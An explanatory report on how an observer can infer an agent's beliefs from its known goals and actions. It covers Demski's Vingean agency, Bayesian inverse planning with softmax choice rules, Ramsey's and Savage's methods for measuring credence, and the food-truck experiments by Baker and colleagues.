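# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its known goals

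## Alice, Bob and the cheese

People often infer what someone believes from what she wants and what she does. Suppose Bob knows that Alice wants cheese. When she comes to a fork in a corridor and starts to the left, he concludes that she probably thinks there is cheese on the left. She hasn't told him so, but he can infer her belief from her goal and her movement. This is *belief attribution*, which means using a hypothesis about what an agent believes to explain or predict what she does. People rarely notice doing it because it is so ordinary, as when they see a man pat his pockets at his own front door and conclude that he probably thinks his keys are in one of them.

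The cheese example comes from "Vingean Agency", a 2022 post by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents. The post is mainly about what happens when an observer watches an agent who knows more than he does. If Bob thinks Alice is better informed than he is, he may not need to keep her beliefs separate from his own.

### Beliefs, desires and numbers

If the left-hand corridor turns out to be empty, Alice's belief that there is cheese on the left is wrong, but her desire for cheese is only unsatisfied. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, makes the same distinction, saying that beliefs concern what is true and goals concern what is good. Bob takes Alice's desire as given (it is a *known goal*) and tries to infer her belief.

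Few beliefs are all-or-nothing. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. If Alice has no idea whether the cheese is on the left or the right, her credence that it is on the left is 0.5; if she is nearly sure it is on the left, her credence might be 0.95. Two people can have different credences about the same thing without either having made a mistake. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) gives the example of a coin toss that two people initially regard as 50-50. One then sees how the coin landed and becomes almost certain, while the other has seen nothing and has no reason to change their credence.

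Evidence moves credences, and *Bayes' rule* gives the size of the move. Suppose Alice starts at 0.5 and then catches a smell of cheese that seems to come from the left. Smells in corridors mislead, so say that she would get this impression with probability 0.8 if the cheese were on the left and 0.2 if it were on the right. Under the rule she weighs each possibility by how likely she thought it beforehand, times how strongly it predicted the smell:

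P(left | smell) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Alice's starting belief matters too. If she had remembered that the cheese is usually on the right, and so started at 0.2, the same smell would have raised her belief only to 0.5.

*Expected utility* connects credences to acts. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. Suppose finding cheese has a utility of 10 for Alice, finding none has a utility of 0, and she has time to try only one side. If her credence that the cheese is on the left is 0.8, going left has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and going right has 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she goes left. If the left-hand corridor were so long that the walk reduced her utility by 7, going left would have an expected utility of only 1,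 and she would go right even though she still thought the cheese was probably on the left.

Bob also has credences, some of them about Alice's credences, and Bayes' rule applies to them in the same way. But he is a *bounded observer*, which can mean that he lacks facts or that he lacks the computing capacity to work out what follows from the facts he has. In the first case, he might not know where the cheese is. In the second, he might have an accurate plan of a large maze with Alice and the cheese marked on it. The plan determines which first turn leads to the cheese, but Bob does not know which turn that is until he has traced the paths. Standard theory has trouble with this second kind of ignorance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows, so Bob would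 know the right turn as soon as he had the plan.

### An agent who knows more than her observer

Demski's post starts by supposing that Alice is smarter than Bob in every way. More precisely, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. Bob doesn't have to share Alice's goals, but he expects her to pursue them effectively. In particular, he expects whatever she does to work at least as well as the best plan he can think of.

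This makes it hard for Bob to predict what Alice will do. If she has seen a map that he hasn't, every turn of her route may look odd to him. But he can narrow his expectations by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. She will probably end up with the cheese, and she will not walk into the trap he has noticed, since by assumption she knows about it too. Demski calls this *Vingean agency*. An agent has it relative to an observer when the observer can predict the agent only through its goals, because the agent knows everything the observer knows and perhaps more.

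The term "Vingean uncertainty" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on what an observer can and cannot expect of an agent smarter than the observer, quotes his account of trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. A writer would have to be as clever as the character to write down exactly what the character would think.

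The article's main example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So its programmers, who could not play that well, gave up the ability to predict its moves when they built it. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the results of its moves better than the moves themselves.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, having no better idea, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A made-up rival, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using those same probabilities. On any single turn, the spectator's predictions for the two players are identical, but he expects very different results at the end of the game because he thinks Deep Blue chooses good moves and knows RandomBlue doesn't. Only an observer with limited computing power can be in this position. With enough computing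 power, he could follow his move-by-move probabilities through to the end of the game, and his opinion about the winner would have to agree with them. The spectator also learns different things from a move he thought was poor, concluding that it probably was poor if RandomBlue made it, but mostly that it was better than he had realised if Deep Blue did.

The better-informed agent can be one's own future self. A person about to visit a new city may plan her driving route but not her individual steps, trusting her future self to work out the rest. *Embedded Agency* gives this as an example of reasoning about an agent whose exact choices one cannot yet predict.

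### The spectrum of relative knowledge

Vingean agency depends on the observer, and it can go away. If Bob comes to understand more about the world than Alice does, or becomes better at calculating the consequences of what he believes, he no longer has to predict her from her goals alone. Demski describes a spectrum. At one end, Alice knows everything Bob knows and more. At the other, her behaviour is so simple that Bob can predict it completely, as he could with a clockwork mouse that always turns left. In between, each knows some things the other does not. Most real pairs of people presumably fall in the middle. For example, Alice may have smelled the cheese, while Bob has seen someone move it since.

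Existing theories of agency fall at different points along this line. Demski says that Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power is "arguably" near the Vingean end. It compares the outcome an agent reaches with what chance would produce. In a maze with six two-way forks and a single route to the cheese, Alice would reach the cheese one time in 64 if she turned at random. If she gets there every time, Bob can credit her with a good deal of optimisation power without having foreseen any of her turns. Demski puts Alex Flint's account of optimisation at the predictable end. In that account, an observer who knows how a whole system works looks for a set of states that the system keeps moving towards from many starting points.

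The representation theorems of decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, also treat the agent as fully predictable. They show that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as though she had credences and utilities and maximised expected utility. They start from all of the agent's decisions, including decisions about situations she will never face. This worries Demski because it means the best-developed account of what it is to have beliefs and desires assumes we already know everything Alice would do, and from that point of view she no longer has Vingean agency.

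The disappearance may not matter. Someone who could track every molecule could predict that a helium balloon will rise without using the concept of density, and that is no objection to density. When a reader raised this point, Demski answered that he was faulting expected utility theory. The theory covers a lot about agents but very little about how their being agents relates to their bringing things about, and he suspects that leaving out the observer's uncertainty is one source of this gap. That seems reasonable, but it does not show that Vingean agency is what the theory lacks.

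Children are a harder case for the view that Vingean agency is all there is to agency. Demski's *Meaning & Agency* tries to formalize Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. A reader objected that children are plainly agents even though adults do everything more competently. Demski replied that children surprise him often enough in pursuing their own goals to count as agents. He added that an observer who isn't surprised by a child or an animal can still judge it from a perspective with less data or less time to compute than his own. The 2022 post gives the example of ants. Demski understands how they find the food in his house, so from his own perspective they have minimal Vingean agency, but it usually takes him less thought to ignore the mechanism and assume that they find the food.

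### What the cheese example leaves open

Treating something as an agent usually means giving it beliefs as well as goals. In Demski's starting case, Bob does not think Alice is mistaken about anything, so he can do no better than use his own beliefs as a proxy for hers and work out what someone with her goals should do. Demski concludes that Bob has "minimal use" for attributing beliefs to her. A footnote to this passage qualifies that conclusion with the cheese example. Once Alice starts moving in some direction, Bob might usefully conclude that she probably thinks there is cheese there, so modelling her as having beliefs is "certainly not useless". Demski reconciles the two remarks by adding that Bob can directly conclude that there probably is cheese in that direction, without tracking her beliefs separately from his own.

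Whether the reconciliation works depends on what "use" means, and the word covers several things that are worth taking one at a time.

Bob can infer what Alice believes from her goal and her action only if he assumes something about how her beliefs and goals lead to what she does. Alice might turn left out of habit, or because she knows that the left-hand passage bends round and comes out on the right. If the corridor on one side is long enough, as in the sums above, she might walk away from where she thinks the cheese is.

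Once he has made the inference, must he record the result anywhere other than in his own model of the world? A similar question arises in psychology. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2025) imagine two people in a room with an apple on the table. One of them could store the fact about the apple twice, once in her own model of the world and once in her model of the other person's model. Because the two share so much of what they know, she could instead rely on that overlap and use a less demanding method. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) contrast observers who construct a model of how another agent models her surroundings with observers who only track what the other agent knows. This report calls these strategies *belief tracking* and *knowledge tracking*.

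Finally, we can test whether a record of Alice's beliefs helps Bob predict what she does next. We compare two observers with the same facts and computing capacity, only one of whom keeps such a record, and check whether that observer predicts better and whether the improvement is worth the effort of keeping the record.

The answers to these questions can differ. Bob might be able to infer a belief but have no reason to record it separately, which is roughly Demski's position on the well-informed Alice. Or he might have to record it separately because he disagrees with it, but it still wouldn't help him predict what Alice does, because she will never act on it.

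## From a known goal and an observed act to a belief

Alice reaches a T-junction and turns left. Bob knows that she wants the cheese, and he wonders how confident he should be that she thinks it is on the left. To get an answer from Bayes' rule he has to start with the reverse question: supposing she did think so, how likely would she be to turn left? The rule combines his answer with what he thought about her beliefs beforehand:

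P(belief | act, goal) ∝ P(act | belief, goal) × P(belief)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". As in the calculation about the smell of cheese, Bob divides each result by the total for all the beliefs he is considering.

P(act | belief, goal) is the *likelihood*, and it requires a theory of how Alice decides. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses a model of planning. Such a model normally runs forwards, from what an agent wants and believes to what she does. An observer can run it backwards to work out which mental states would have produced the behaviour he saw, a method called *inverse planning*. The paper assumes that the agent's beliefs match her surroundings and infers her goal. Bob knows Alice's goal and wants to infer her belief, but he can use the same equation with the roles of goal and belief swapped.

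P(belief) is Bob's *prior*, meaning how probable he thought each belief was before she moved. It should reflect what he knows about her evidence. If he saw her peer down both corridors, for instance, he should give little weight to her being wrong. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, include this in their model. Their agent updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule on whatever is in her line of sight, so an observer who knows where she has stood can follow how her beliefs changed. (Strictly, the prior should also depend on her goal, because people who badly want something to be true sometimes talk themselves into it. The example below ignores wishful thinking.)

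### The softmax choice rule

Bob needs a *choice rule*, an assumed link from Alice's beliefs and goals to the probability of each act, and it should allow for mistakes. If he assumed that she always takes the act with the higher expected utility, every likelihood would be 1 or 0 (ties aside), and one careless turn to the right would convince him for good that she didn't think the cheese was on the left. Ideally, the rule should also make mistakes less likely when they would lose her more expected utility.

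The usual choice is the *softmax* rule, which both papers by Baker and his colleagues use:

P(act | belief, goal) = exp(β × EU(act)) / [sum of exp(β × EU) over all the acts open to her]

EU is expected utility, worked out from the belief that Bob is testing. The number β is a precision parameter. At β = 0 Alice picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to a perfect maximiser. When there are only two acts, the rule reduces to

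P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D))

where D is the expected utility of going left minus that of going right. At a precision of 3, an advantage of 0.1 makes her go left 57 per cent of the time, and an advantage of 0.8 makes her go left 92 per cent of the time. Making both corridors longer by the same amount changes nothing, because only the difference matters. The precision also has no meaning apart from the scale of the utilities. If the cheese counted as 10, as it did in the earlier sums, a precision of 0.3 would do the work that 3 does when it counts as 1.

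The expected utility in the exponent is calculated from the agent's belief, even if that belief is false. Baker and colleagues illustrate this in the 2011 paper with a student named Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Although the walk was pointless given the facts, it was sensible if Harold believed the library was open, and the choice rule then gives it a high probability.

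The exponential form is mostly a convenience. It is easy to compute and makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but Bob has no independent reason to think that Alice's mistakes follow it exactly.

### One left turn

For simplicity, Bob considers only two hypotheses, which he thinks are equally likely. The *left hypothesis* is that Alice has a credence of 0.9 that the cheese is on the left, and the *right hypothesis* is that she has a credence of 0.9 that it is on the right. The corridors are the same length, finding the cheese is worth 1, and finding nothing is worth 0.

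If the left hypothesis is true, going left has an expected utility of 0.9 for her and going right has 0.1, so D is 0.8. At a precision of 3 she turns left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.4)) = 0.917. If the right hypothesis is true, D is −0.8 and she turns left with probability 0.083. Then she turns left, and Bob's probability for the left hypothesis becomes

(0.5 × 0.917) / (0.5 × 0.917 + 0.5 × 0.083) = 0.917

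The 0.917 is Bob's probability that Alice's credence is 0.9. The two numbers are close only by coincidence. At a precision of 10, Bob would be more than 99.9 per cent sure that her credence is 0.9.

Bob's answer depends heavily on Alice's precision. If she is more careless, with a precision of 1, she turns left with probability 0.69 under the left hypothesis and 0.31 under the right hypothesis, so Bob's probability for the left hypothesis rises only from 0.5 to 0.69. If he thinks her precision is equally likely to be 1 or 3, he averages the likelihoods and gets 0.80.

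Bob's conclusion also depends on his prior. At a precision of 3, a left turn is about 11 times as probable under the left hypothesis as under the right one, so seeing it multiplies his odds on the left hypothesis by about 11, whatever they were before. If he had heard someone tell Alice that the cheese was on the right, he might have given the left hypothesis a probability of only 0.2. The same turn would then raise it to 0.73.

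All of this assumes that Alice is looking for the cheese. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she is only out for a stroll, in which case she turns left or right at random. The probability of a left turn is now 0.7 × 0.917 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.79 on the left hypothesis and 0.21 on the right hypothesis. After seeing a left turn, Bob therefore gives the left hypothesis a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.917. Greater precision can't fully make up for this, because even if Alice never made a mistake when looking for cheese, one left turn would take him only to 0.85. Bob also learns nothing about whether she is strolling. He expected a left turn with probability 0.5 either way, so his probability that she is strolling stays at 0.3.

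Bob's choice of hypotheses affects the result too. He omitted the possibility that Alice has no idea where the cheese is. Suppose he adds a third hypothesis, on which her credence in "left" is 0.5, and gives all three equal priors. With no strolling and a precision of 3, a left turn raises the probability of the left hypothesis to 0.61, leaves the new one at 0.33 and lowers the right hypothesis to 0.06. Bob can still be fairly sure that Alice doesn't think the cheese is on the right, but he is much less sure that she has an opinion at all.

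### Predicting the next turn

Now suppose that someone calls Alice back to the junction before she has seen what is at the end of the left corridor, and she has to choose again. The 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues includes a formula for this kind of prediction, again with goals in the place of beliefs. The observer works out how likely the next act would be on each hypothesis, then averages those figures, weighting each hypothesis by the probability he now gives it. At a precision of 3, with no chance of a stroll, Bob's probability for a second left turn is

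0.917 × 0.917 + 0.083 × 0.083 = 0.85

Before he saw her first turn it was 0.5. At a precision of 1 the same calculation gives only 0.57.

A simpler observer might reach about 0.85 by assuming that people repeat themselves. But suppose that, while Alice was away, someone blocked part of the left corridor, and the detour reduces the value of going left by 0.5. An observer who has recorded only "she went left" can't tell how much this will change her choice, but Bob can work it out. On the left hypothesis, going left is now worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 against 0.1 for going right, so she still goes left with probability 0.71. On the right hypothesis, she goes left with probability 0.02. Bob's weighted average is 0.65, compared with 0.37 if he hadn't seen the first turn.

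More turns also help Bob judge whether Alice is looking for the cheese at all, which a single turn could not do. Suppose again that the chance of a stroll is 0.3, and that she returns to the unblocked junction several times without learning anything new. Two left turns in a row lower the probability that she is strolling from 0.3 to 0.20 and raise the probability of the left hypothesis from 0.79 to 0.89. If she instead goes left, right, left and right, Bob should put the probability of a stroll at about 0.82, because someone with a firm belief about where the cheese is would rarely alternate like that.

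### Varying the cost

Using only two hypotheses is a simplification, because Alice's credence that the cheese is on the left could be anything from 0 to 1. Bob can learn little about that credence from one turn. Even if she is a perfect maximiser, which is the most favourable case for Bob, a left turn when the corridors are equally long shows only that her credence in "left" is at least 0.5, so it could be 0.51 or 1.

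Bob learns more if the left path is the costlier one. Call Alice's credence in "left" p and the extra cost of the left path c. Going left is worth p − c to her, and going right is worth 1 − p. She goes left when p − c is greater than 1 − p, which works out as

p > (1 + c) / 2

If the left path costs 0.2 more, she turns left only when her credence exceeds 0.6. If it costs 0.5 more, the threshold is 0.75. So if she goes left at 0.2 and right at 0.5, her credence must lie between 0.6 and 0.75. Bob could then try an extra cost of 0.35, where the threshold is 0.675, and each further trial at the midpoint would halve the interval.

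Cost has a similar effect when Alice sometimes makes mistakes. The table uses Bob's original two hypotheses again, with equal priors and a precision of 3.

| Extra cost of the left path | Credence above which a perfect maximiser goes left | Bob's probability for the left hypothesis after a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the right path costs more) | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
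| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Anyone might take the easy path, but if Alice takes the hard one, she probably has a reason. Bob already knows her goal, so the reason is likely something she believes.

Varying the cost also lets Bob separate Alice's credence from her precision, which he can't do when the corridors are equal. Suppose he has watched her many times at the equal junction and she went left 69 per cent of the time. She may be confident but careless, with a credence of 0.9 and a precision of 1, or doubtful but careful, with a credence of about 0.63 and a precision of 3. Both produce the same behaviour there, so watching her for longer at that junction won't help. With an extra cost of 0.5 on the left, the confident Alice still goes left 57 per cent of the time, but the doubtful Alice does so only 33 per cent of the time. Whatever her precision, the cost at which she goes left exactly half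 the time gives her credence through the same formula as before.

For the method to work, Bob does need to know how much Alice wants the cheese, because he has to weigh that against the effort of walking. If the cheese is worth 2 to her instead of 1, an extra cost of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.625, and Bob will overestimate her confidence if he keeps using 0.75. Harold's trip is ambiguous in the same way. Perhaps he thought the library was probably open. Or perhaps, as Baker and colleagues suggest, he was almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he crossed the campus anyway.

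Economists often face this problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that many combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the same choices, and that researchers usually handle this by assuming what people expect. He would rather have survey respondents state their expectations as probabilities. Bob could also ask Alice what she believes. If he can't, and he doesn't know how much she wants the cheese either, he has to estimate her goal and belief together, which is harder and involves inverse reinforcement learning.

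### Ramsey's crossroads and Savage's geologist

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey set out the idea of measuring a belief by what someone will give up for it. One of his examples is also about a fork in the road. A traveller thinks that one of two roads is probably the right one, and sees somebody across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk to ask, so the greatest distance he would walk is a measure of his confidence.

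Suppose that asking a reliable passer-by lowers Alice's utility by d. If she asks, she is sure to find the cheese, so her expected utility is 1 − d. If she follows her own opinion, and her credence in it is p, her expected utility is p. She is indifferent when d = 1 − p, so if she would ask only if d is at most 0.1, her credence is 0.9.

The traditional way to measure a belief was to offer someone a bet and find the worst odds he would accept. Ramsey thought this basically sound but inexact, partly because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and partly because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it. The error can be large. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.7 that the cheese is on the left, holds a ticket that pays £100 if it is, and places a value on money proportional to its square root. She will sell the ticket for as little as £49, because the square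 root of 49 is 0.7 times the square root of 100. If Bob assumes that every pound is worth the same to her, he will infer a credence of 0.49 and conclude that she thinks the cheese is slightly more likely to be on the right.

Ramsey's solution was to measure utilities first. For this he needed a proposition that the person believes to degree one half and that is *ethically neutral*, meaning that the person doesn't care about its truth for its own sake. The person's choices between gambles on this proposition show which differences in value are equal for them. Ramsey could use these to build a utility scale, and then use the scale to work out the person's credences in other propositions. Requiring ethical neutrality is awkward, because people care about the truth of many propositions for their own sake. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a representation theorem that doesn't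 require it.

Experimental economists have another way around the problem, rewarding people with chances of a prize. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide to this family of methods, notes that the older technique of scoring people's stated probabilities requires them to be neutral about risk, and recommends a series of two-way choices instead. For example, Bob could offer Alice a choice between a prize if the cheese is on the left and a 70 per cent chance of the same prize, then repeat the offer with a 75 per cent chance, and so on. He carries out one of her choices, picked at random, so she has a reason to take each one seriously. If she prefers the cheese bet to the 70 per cent chance but not to the 75 per cent one, her credence is between 0.70 and 0.75. Her feelings about money don't affect the result, because the prize is the same on both sides. The guide credits the proposal to Grether in 1981,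 but adds that it really comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

Savage's theory of probability rests on comparisons of this sort, in which a person can bet on either of two events for the same prize, and her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. The T-junction with equal corridors gives Alice such a choice. But Savage's theorem needs all of a person's choices to determine her exact credences, a requirement Healy dismisses as "too many questions" in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides last updated in March 2026.

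In 1971 Savage published a paper on eliciting people's personal probabilities. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006) is a Japanese commentary on its last section, which covers the practical difficulties, and quotes long passages of that section. Most of Savage's paper concerns *proper scoring rules*, which are payment schemes under which people expect to do best if they report the probabilities they really have. The quadratic rule is a simple example. Alice reports a probability r that the cheese is on the left, and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if it is there and r² if it isn't. If her credence is 0.7 and she reports 0.7, she expects to pay 0.21. She expects to pay 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain that the cheese is on the left.

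Savage also gave an example that doesn't use a questionnaire. An oil company wants a geologist's opinion on how much a planned well will yield, so it offers to sell him shares in the well at various prices. The prices at which he buys show what he expects, much as the costs at which Alice still goes left show what she expects. But this works only if the company would drill regardless of his opinion. If it drills only when his opinion is favourable, an unfavourable opinion means there will be no well to settle the bet.

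Bob's task is easier than the company's because he doesn't have to pay Alice or know where the cheese turned out to be. He only needs her to choose in earnest. But he can't set the prices, as the company can. An observer who only watches has to wait for circumstances to change the trade-offs, and he may never see the comparison he wants.

Some of the obstacles on Savage's list apply to both. Large stakes make an expert think harder, but they also bring back the distortion in the £49 ticket, so Savage hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would work better. Very small probabilities are almost impossible to measure. In the corridor, telling a credence of 0.99999 from one of 0.999999 would take two amounts of extra walking whose disutilities differ by less than 0.00002 of the value of the cheese, and nobody adjusts their walking that finely.

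Alice's belief may also be vague. Savage wrote that people find it hard to elicit even their own probabilities, and that their first reactions often change a great deal when they think through the implications. *The Measurement of Belief* reports that almost everyone who has worked on the problem is similarly uneasy about always asking for the next decimal place. If Alice wavers when the extra cost is 0.35, she may have a definite credence near 0.675 and be choosing a little noisily, or she may have no definite credence within the interval from 0.6 to 0.75. One answer is to describe her belief by a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. The interval is probably enough for most of what Bob wants to predict.

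### When an act is uninformative

An act changes Bob's estimate of what Alice believes only if it is more probable under some of the beliefs she might hold than under others. Alice would walk up the stem of the T towards the junction on either hypothesis, so the likelihoods are equal and Bob keeps his prior.

The mazes in the 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues show how much an inference from an agent's actions depends on the alternatives it had. In one maze, a wall stands between the agent and two possible goals, A and B, and the shortest path to either goes round the end of the wall. Until the agent has passed the wall, its path is no evidence for one goal over the other. In another version, the wall has a gap that would have saved time for an agent heading for B, so the same steps round the end of the wall are evidence against B.

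A forced act is the extreme case. If a locked door blocks the right-hand corridor, Alice turns left with probability 1 whatever she thinks, so her turn is no evidence about her beliefs. If Bob doesn't know about the door, he will do the usual calculation and get 0.917, with no sign that the result is unfounded.

A large difference in cost between the paths nearly forces Alice's choice. Suppose the left path costs 2 more than the right one, a difference of twice the cheese's value. Alice will almost certainly go right on either hypothesis, and when she does, Bob's probability for the left hypothesis falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

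If she goes left anyway, and Bob has no other explanation available, the softmax rule with a precision of 3 puts his probability for the left hypothesis at 0.99. Going left was extremely unlikely under the left hypothesis, but about a hundred times less likely still under the right one. That would be a bad inference. If he had allowed the original 0.3 chance of a stroll, his probability would be 0.53 for the left hypothesis and 0.94 for the stroll. When an act makes no sense under any belief Bob is considering, the most likely explanation is that he is wrong about how she is choosing.

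In their 2011 study, Baker and colleagues showed people 78 short animations of an agent walking round a campus. In five of them, the agent's path was irrational under their model, because another route was more efficient whatever the agent wanted or believed at the start. They analysed those five separately.

A wrong choice rule is more dangerous than a forced act that Bob knows about, because the formula still gives him a probability that looks informative. If Alice always turns left out of habit, her turn is no evidence of where she thinks the cheese is, but Bob will still get 0.917. If she is avoiding the cheese, he has her belief backwards. She may also know that he is watching. If she wants the cheese to herself and expects him to follow, she might start to the right and double back later. Savage described a similar problem with experts. A client who finds that an expert tends to be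 too optimistic may start to discount what he says. If the expert suspects this, Savage warned, the two of them "may well be on the escalator to perdition", presumably because each will keep correcting for the other.

Bob can partly protect himself by considering several choice rules at once, as he did with the stroll. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for the next place. Baker and colleagues build a different model for each possibility. A model with a single fixed goal can explain her turn only as noise, by giving her a low precision. In a model where goals can change, the same turn can be good evidence about where she now wants to go.

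But Bob can't account for every way a person might fail to act on her beliefs. In *Psychological Probabilities*, an early paper on this subject, Savage accepted expected utility theory for the sake of discussion, but conceded that its psychological assumptions were "quite naive" and that we should expect it to fail in many contexts. Bob's inference depends on the same assumptions, though the precision parameter relaxes them slightly. It is most reliable in simple situations like the corridor, where Alice has few options and one obvious reason to choose between them.

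## Experiments on how people infer beliefs from actions

The calculations above show what Bob should conclude from Alice's turn if his assumptions are right. Psychologists have tested whether people draw similar conclusions. They show people short animations of a character moving around, ask what the character wants and believes, and compare the answers with those of a model that reasons as Bob does.

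### The food trucks

In the 2011 study by Baker and colleagues, a graduate student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From his door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The participant sees the whole map, including the Lebanese truck in the far spot, with shading over the area the student can't currently see.

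The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building. When he sees the Lebanese truck, he turns back and eats at the Korean one. On average, participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it isn't on the map. He would have stopped at the Korean truck if he hadn't hoped for something better, and he turned down the Lebanese truck, so he must have been looking for the Mexican one. He must also have thought it reasonably likely to be there, or the walk wouldn't have been worth it.

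The 78 animations differed in the buildings, the starting point, the route and the number of trucks. Baker and colleagues analysed ratings from 16 people in MIT's subject pool. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Nobody told them what the student liked, so they had to infer both his desires and his beliefs. Bob's task is easier because he already knows that Alice wants cheese.

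Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, reported the experiment again and added more rival models. Their description of the participants matches the 2011 one, including the one man who misunderstood the instructions, so this looks like a second analysis of the same ratings and shouldn't count as a replication. The 2011 analysis left out the animations that stopped partway, because many participants seemed to find them confusing. The 2017 analysis included them and left out only the five animations with irrational routes.

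The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
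| Student never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs the student nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes the student knows where everything is had a near-zero correlation with participants' judgments of his beliefs, which shows that participants weren't simply reporting what was really behind the building. This model also infers his desires poorly, because a student who knew where everything was would never walk past a truck and come back to it.

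The model with free walking fails because it ignores the effort of walking. If walking took no effort, the student might look behind the building even if he saw only a slight chance of finding what he wanted there, so his walk would be weak evidence of his beliefs. Similarly, in the corridor example, Alice's left turn is better evidence of her belief when the left path takes more effort. People's judgements of what the student wanted and expected did depend on how far he had to walk before he could see the far spot.

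The motion-cue model attributes no mental states to the student. It adds up how far the student moved towards each truck or towards an alternative, using weights fitted to people's ratings. It did as well as the full model for beliefs, which complicates the interpretation of the experiment.

### Why desires fit better than beliefs

The full model predicted people's judgements of desires better than their judgements of beliefs in both analyses. In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because actions point more directly to desires than to beliefs. For example, reaching for a glass shows that someone wants it, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is inside.

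The animations fall into seven broad types, such as those in which the student checks the far spot and returns to the near truck. The 2017 analysis found that participants gave much the same desire ratings to every animation of a type, so a model could predict these ratings well by getting the seven averages right. Belief ratings also changed with smaller details of the layout. The full model's predictions varied about three times as much within types for beliefs as for desires, measured by variance, but they matched people's reactions to those details only loosely. When Baker and colleagues averaged the ratings within each type, the correlation between the model and participants rose to 0.91 for beliefs, compared with 0.97 for desires.

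Participants probably also find it harder to judge the student's beliefs because they don't know what he likes. Bob would similarly misjudge Alice's confidence if he were wrong about how much she wanted the cheese. The student may have walked round the building because he was fairly sure of finding the Mexican truck, or because he liked Mexican food so much that a small chance was enough. Baker and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this uncertainty, which they could have done by telling some participants the student's preferences before asking about his beliefs.

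### Experiments with a known goal

In the second experiment in the 2017 paper, participants know the walker's preferences, but they judge where food carts are rather than what he believes. Three carts stand in the north, west and east of a building, and participants can't see which is where. They know that the walker prefers Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that he keeps searching until he finds the best cart that is open. The Colombian cart is always open, but either of the others may be closed. The walker can see a cart only when it is in his line of sight. For each of 19 paths, 176 people recruited online judged from the path alone how likely each of the six possible arrangements was.

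On one path the walker looks at the north cart, goes on to look at the west cart, then returns to the north cart and eats there. A participant can work out the whole arrangement from this:

- The north cart can't be the Afghan one. If it had been open he would have stayed, and if it had been closed he couldn't have eaten there later.
- After seeing the west cart he stopped looking for Afghan food, so that cart must be the Afghan one, and it must be closed.
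- He then settled for the north cart without checking the east, so the north cart is Burmese and the east cart is Colombian.

Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the full model also favoured it. Over all the paths, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for a version in which the walker knew everything from the start and 0.61 for motion cues. The two lower figures are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals that start at 0.24 and 0.10 respectively.

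These participants inferred a fact about the world, as Demski says Bob can when he sees Alice turn left and concludes directly that there is probably cheese on the left. Nobody asked them what the walker believed, but they apparently took into account that he didn't know at first where the carts were, since a model that left this out matched their answers much less well. So the experiment doesn't show that people can ignore an agent's beliefs when they learn about the world from its behaviour.

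Infants seem able to make a simpler inference of this kind. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, showed infants computer-animated figures and measured how long they looked, assuming that infants look longer at something they didn't expect. One experiment tested whether infants would infer from a figure's action that a hidden object was in its way. Looking times indicated that 12-month-olds did, but 9-month-olds failed the test.

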